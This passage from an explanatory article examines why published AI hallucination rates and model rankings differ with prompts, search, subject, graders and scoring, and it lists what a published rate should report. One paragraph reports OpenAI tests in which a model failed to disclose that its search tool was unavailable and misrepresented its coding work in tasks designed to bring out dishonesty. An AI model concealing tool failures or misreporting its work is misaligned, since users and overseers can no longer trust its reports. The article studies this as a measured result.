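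A developer's own test can also change between releases. OpenAI has published two charts that include GPT-5 Thinking's error rates on ChatGPT-like prompts with search on. In the chart for the GPT-5 launch, 4.5% of the model's claims had errors and 4.8% of its responses had major errors. In the GPT-5.2 card, the first figure is lower, at 1.1%, and the second is higher, at 7.3%.

OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models and notes that this may change their scores slightly. But an update to the model would normally move both rates in the same direction. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, how it splits replies into claims, or the definition of a major error. Its later card for GPT-6 Astra cautions that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, and the same caution makes sense for hallucination rates.

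### Room to abstain and longer answers

The instructions about format can leave a model more or less room to abstain. OpenAI took questions about images, removed the images, and counted how often the model tried to answer anyway:

| Instructions about the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |

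GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 35 percentage points higher under strict instructions, while GPT-5.1 Thinking's barely changed. OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 Thinking following the format instruction when it conflicted with abstaining. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two sets of prompts are otherwise identical, so some of the difference could come from the questions themselves. Still, GPT-5.2 Thinking could look much worse in a test that requires a bare number, perhaps only to make grading easier, than in one that allows a sentence.

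When a model gives longer answers, it can make more errors without its hallucination rate rising. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on HalluHard's law questions barely changed between low and high reasoning effort. But the judge found 1,184 claims to check at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, so the number that failed rose from about 547 to 651.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Comparing two models on the same tests avoids some of these problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose modestly.

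Astra also had fewer misses than Sol, so it must have given at least 45% fewer wrong answers per question (1 − 51 ÷ 92). It must also have given fewer wrong answers per attempt, so it does better with any of the usual denominators. Most of the improvement came from questions that Sol would have answered wrongly and on which Astra abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

OpenAI's own tests also favour Astra. It made fewer errors in conversations that users had flagged, and it was better at disclosing that its search tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to bring out dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. OpenAI ran the search and coding tests without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour.

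The sizes of these improvements aren't comparable. Neither a 45% fall in wrong answers to obscure questions nor a tenfold difference when a tool is broken predicts how many fewer errors a user will see with search turned on.

It is still useful that both tests favour Astra, because they have different weaknesses. The flagged conversations may favour a newer model, since they come from older models' errors. AA-Omniscience doesn't have this problem with Sol and Astra, because its questions date from 2025, before either model came out, but they are less like those of ordinary users. Both tests are unlikely to favour Astra by mistake, so the results are good evidence that it invents less than Sol, but not of how much less.

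### When rankings disagree

Published results show that changing the test often changes the order of the models as well as their hallucination rates, so a buyer's choice of model can depend on which test they use.

Search alone can do this. On OpenAI's ChatGPT-like prompts, the response-level rates for three generations of models were:

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
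| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking when neither model used search, but 1.5 percentage points worse when both did. That 1.5-point gap could be chance, but search clearly helped GPT-5 Thinking more.

A model's rank can also change with the subject. Fan and colleagues tested 15 model configurations without search, and we can use their published rates to calculate rank correlations between fields. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order in both fields, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.95 between law and research, 0.86 between law and coding, and 0.79 between research and coding. DeepSeek Reasoner came ninth in law and last in coding.

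These correlations are high partly because the 15 configurations include small, weak models that do badly in every field. The correlations are a poor guide to choosing between two leading models. For example, with search on, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than GPT-5.2 Thinking in research but much worse in coding.

Rankings also depend on how a test scores long answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI grades against doctors' criteria, longer replies can score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore lowers the scores of replies longer than 2,000 characters and raises those of shorter ones. This adjustment moves GPT-6 Astra from third to first among the five models in OpenAI's table. Its unadjusted score is 56.9, behind GPT-5.6 Terra (58.7) and GPT-5.5 (58.4). HealthBench measures the general quality of health answers, but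 a hallucination test that counted correct claims would have the same problem.

The choice of score can matter even more. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from September 2026, Astra had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, but MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't have learned most of the answers, so it must have abstained on nearly everything.

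Prompts and graders can also change how models rank. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA, stating the scoring rule in the question put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Fiedler found that a grader's errors could reverse a comparison between two models.

None of this means that the tests are unreliable. A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when someone repeats it, and two reliable tests can still disagree. Suppose a tester runs two tests twice each. One asks obscure questions without search, and the other asks for summaries of documents:

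| Hallucination rate | Obscure questions, run 1 | Obscure questions, run 2 | Summaries, run 1 | Summaries, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Model B | 30% | 29% | 4% | 5% |
| Model C | 40% | 41% | 6% | 6% |

Each test ranks the models in the same order every time it is run, but model A comes first on obscure questions and last on summaries. It may be good at declining questions it would get wrong, but prone to making claims that the document it is summarizing doesn't support.

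Averaging the two tests doesn't settle which model is best. Model A has the lowest average rate, mainly because the rates on obscure questions are further apart and so dominate the average. If the tester averages the models' ranks instead, model B comes first. Model B is the best choice for someone who needs summaries, regardless of either average.

### What a published rate should state

A reader can compare two hallucination rates only if both testers publish enough detail to show what differed. The minimum is:

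- **Model version.** A name such as "GPT-5 Thinking" can refer to different versions in different charts.
- **Date.** Testers also need to date any corrections. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the original test incorrectly.
- **Settings.** These include reasoning effort and any fallback to another model.
- **Tools.** The tester should state whether the model could search the web or open documents, and whether it used them.
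- **Prompts.** The exact wording matters, including any instructions to cite sources, keep to a format or abstain when unsure.
- **Sample.** Readers need the number of questions and how the tester chose them, especially if an older model's errors played a part.
- **Grader accuracy.** The best evidence is the grader's sensitivity and specificity on answers from the models in the test, with people's labels as the standard.
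- **Denominator.** The tester should publish the counts of correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained answers, so that readers can calculate other rates.
- **Interval.** The tester should give a 95% confidence interval and state whether it allows for grading errors.

The counts also help readers spot mistakes. Artificial Analysis once listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0% on AA-Omniscience. In the first results, its net score was 4.8. With no wrong answers, that score would mean the model got only 4.8% of the questions right, but every model in those results attempted at least 42%, so the 0% was probably a missing value.

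A complete statement can still be short. Here is an invented example:

> On 10 November 2026, we tested model A (version 2026-11-03) at medium reasoning effort, without search, on 1,000 questions drawn at random from a public set. Each prompt contained the question and the sentence "If you don't know, say so." The model answered 700 questions correctly and 240 incorrectly, and abstained on 60. It was wrong on 24% of all questions (95% interval 21.4% to 26.6%, not corrected for grading errors). People also labelled 400 of these answers. Our automatic grader marked as wrong 95% of the answers they labelled wrong and 2% of the others.
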